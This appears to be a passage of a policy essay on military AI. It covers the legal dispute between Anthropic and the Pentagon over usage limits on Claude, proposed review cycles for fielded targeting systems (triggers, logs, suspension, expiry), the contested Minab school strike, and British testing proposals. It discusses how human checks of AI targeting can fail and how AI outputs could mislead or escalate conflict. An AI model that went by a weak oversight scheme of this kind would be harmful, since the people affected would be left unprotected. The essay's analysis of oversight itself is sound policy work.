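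The two sides described the limits differently. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during operations and had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call in real time to request an exception. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026).

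The California court had unrebutted evidence that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The two limits existed only in the contract. In May, the company's lawyer told the appeals court in Washington that it was not currently possible to build the weapons limit into the model, according to Courthouse News. A model that identifies a vehicle in an image may receive no information about whether a person or a machine will decide to fire.

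The courts reached different results:

- In August, the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in one of the laws, which requires an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system.
- In September, the appeals court upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this law also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and that the majority applied the word to restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude. The majority attributed the ban to the contract dispute and found no retaliation.

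According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter under this law. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

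The main argument for supplier limits is that a developer has seen how its models fail in training and testing. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. A company can ordinarily refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and the customer can buy elsewhere.

The case against letting suppliers set limits rests on accountability. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier's power to withhold a technology or set conditions on its use is a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. A military with ten suppliers could also face ten sets of rules, and having to call a company for an exception during an attack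 would be a serious problem for an officer.

Anthropic cited AI's unpredictability as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, while judges in the appeals court's majority suggested that the same unpredictability helped justify treating the company as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Unpredictability is therefore a weak reason to single out one supplier, though it is a reason to test every supplier's models.

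A limit based on reliability would be easier to defend if the contract named the test a model must pass for the limit to be lifted. For example, the parties could exclude autonomous attacks until a model met an agreed error rate in trials that the department ran and outsiders observed. No test result can answer a moral objection, but a company that has one can decline the work, and the government can decide whether to find another supplier without punishing the first.

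Limits set by suppliers do little about strategic effects. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and its two remaining limits would not have excluded a submarine tracker that left decisions to humans. A rival cannot see whether the customer keeps to the contract, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. A company can warn early and perhaps cause a delay, but a government that wants to reassure a rival has to make the promise itself.

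### Why one approval is not enough

An accurate assessment can become wrong when suppliers replace models, users find new tasks for them, or rivals respond. Claude models do not change after deployment, according to the California court. The supplier must train a new model to replace an old one, and the department and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. That gives reviewers a clear moment to act, but a security test does not show whether the new model would worry a rival more than the old one did.

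Users' trust in a system can also change after fielding. Horowitz describes a life cycle in which users first trust a technology too much, may later trust it too little as it improves, and ideally end up with accurate expectations. The same tracker could therefore become more dangerous in its second year because its operators had stopped checking it. A navy could detect this by repeating the experiment with planted false contacts. If officers passed on 5 percent of them unchecked before fielding and 12 percent a year later, the system would need a new review even if its software had not changed.

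The following triggers are an illustration.

| Trigger | Example for the tracker | What reviewers check | Until they finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces the classifier | Detection rate, false alarms and their effect on the rival's boats | Keep the old model |
| New mission | A fleet uses a harbour-defence system to trail missile boats | The whole causal chain | No use for the new mission |
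| Larger scale | Sensors or daily contacts double | Combined coverage and time for human checks | Stay at the approved number |
| Export | An ally wants to buy it | The ally's rivals, doctrine and safeguards | No delivery |
| Incident | Crews chase a false contact towards a foreign submarine | Logs, similar past cases and what the rival believed | Suspend the function involved |
| Rival countermeasure | The rival moves its boats or rehearses launch on warning | Whether the original danger has grown or gone | Continue with temporary limits |

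Reviewers need evidence recorded while the system is in use. For each important output, the log should include the model version, the sources and their dates, the system's reported confidence, who approved the result and how long they spent on it. Someone outside the operating unit should keep a copy, because a unit under investigation has a stake in what the log contains. Incident reports from suppliers would also help, and The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026) mentions a Senate bill on such reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

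A named officer whose promotion does not depend on the programme should be able to suspend a function immediately for up to 72 hours, after which the minister must confirm or lift the suspension. Because stopping a working system in a war can also lead to deaths, the officer should be able to stop one data source or one type of target without shutting down everything, and a commander under direct attack could override the order and explain afterwards.

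A military can withdraw a fielded system only if its forces can manage without it. The Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which it had just called an unacceptable risk. Units that regularly practise with an older method could stop using a system much sooner.

Finally, permission should lapse on a fixed date, because small changes may not set off any trigger. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each month that an unnoticed change makes the assessment wrong. The chance that the assessment is wrong is then 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31 percent, after a year and about 52 percent after two. A ministry that accepts a risk of about one in three would renew permission every year. An expiry date also means that the system's sponsor has to show that it is still acceptable, rather than critics having to prove that it has become dangerous.

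The cycle requires staff and causes delays. Sponsors could also evade it by describing a new mission as part of an old one, and renewals could become a formality. An outside office could reduce both problems by choosing a few systems at random each year and comparing their logs with the approved uses.

### AI-supported targeting in the Iran war

The US military has run AI-enabled programmes for war since at least 2017. Its Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines battlefield data and helps identify targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war that began on 28 February 2026. During the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran.

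The table separates what is known about the strike from what people have alleged.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| An American strike hit the school and killed at least 168 people, most of them children | Reported as fact by Arab News |
| American forces used AI to process data during the campaign | Confirmed by the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, who did not name the systems |
| Humans made the final decisions | Cooper's general statement about the use of force, without details of this strike |
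| The data on the school was out of date | Alleged, including in press accounts that cite US officials |
| An algorithm identified the school as a target and human checks missed the error | Reported by War on the Rocks, but the US has not disclosed whether AI played any part |
| The strike may have been a war crime | A UN fact-finding mission has "reasonable grounds to believe" so |

The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

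The cause is unknown, but a review cycle before the war could have included testing the system on old records of buildings whose use had since changed. If it had presented a former military building as a current target without showing the date of its data, testers would have found, when it was easiest to fix, a fault that mattered whatever happened at Minab.

The start of the campaign would have set off the triggers for a new mission and a larger scale. According to Arab News, Israeli analysts reportedly went from about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day with AI, roughly a 700-fold increase if sustained for a year. An approval based on the slower rate would be little reason to trust the system at the faster one.

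If 1 percent of records were out of date, a list of 1,000 targets would include ten mistakes on average. Officers in Gaza reported spending about 20 seconds on each target that AI had identified. At that rate, one person could approve all 1,000 in under six hours but would have little chance of noticing that a building had become a school. If each check instead took 30 minutes and caught 90 percent of the mistakes, one mistake would remain on average, and the work would take 500 hours, or 63 people each working an eight-hour shift. A commander without that many people would have to approve fewer targets. Urgent targets might need a quicker procedure, but a fixed building rarely has to be hit within minutes.

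A rule could require recent imagery and a check against lists of schools and hospitals just before a strike on any fixed target whose record is more than, say, 30 days old. It would apply whether a person or a program had proposed the target. If an error came from an old database that analysts also used, a review limited to AI could miss the cause.

Within hours of the strike, logs could have shown which source supplied the location, how old it was and who approved it. The suspending officer could then have stopped the use of that source and ordered a check of every other target that relied on it. This would have come too late for the children in Minab, but it might have prevented a second such strike. If the logs existed, investigators should also be able to establish what part AI played. The continued silence makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the government has learned anything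 from the case.

The review would also have to cover effects beyond the strike itself. Cooper said that AI tools let commanders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". He was describing a battlefield advantage, but a government that feared losing its missiles in a first strike could take the remark as a reason to launch earlier. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025. Under the proposed cycle, that sale would have required a separate assessment of how Russia would see it.

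### British proposals for testing and transparency

Britain depends more on foreign suppliers, which makes such reviews harder. A War on the Rocks article reports that the new government plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. In August 2026 the government agreed to train British military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine, and in September it announced an AI partnership with the United States. The article calls for mandatory testing and for transparency about how the armed forces use AI, and warns that rapid investment without them could undermine British security.

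Some British policymakers fear an American "kill switch", much as the Pentagon feared one controlled by Anthropic. The danger depends on where a model runs. Anthropic could not shut down the models it had supplied for the Pentagon's systems, but a supplier that ran a model on its own computers could cut off access. British evaluators also now depend on trust and goodwill for access to the most advanced American models, so a legal duty to test would have little effect if a company could refuse to provide its model.

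The ministry could use its contracts to require suppliers to give British evaluators each replacement model before it enters service, report serious incidents elsewhere, and let the armed forces keep the previous version until tests are complete. Britain has less buying power than the United States, so it might have to pay more or accept an older model in return.

War on the Rocks notes that little is known about how well human checks work in practice. The ministry could publish how long officers typically spend reviewing a recommendation, how often they reject one and how many planted errors they catch, while keeping the targets and the models' detection rates secret. If officers rejected almost nothing and missed most of the planted errors, Parliament would know that their review was not much of a safeguard.
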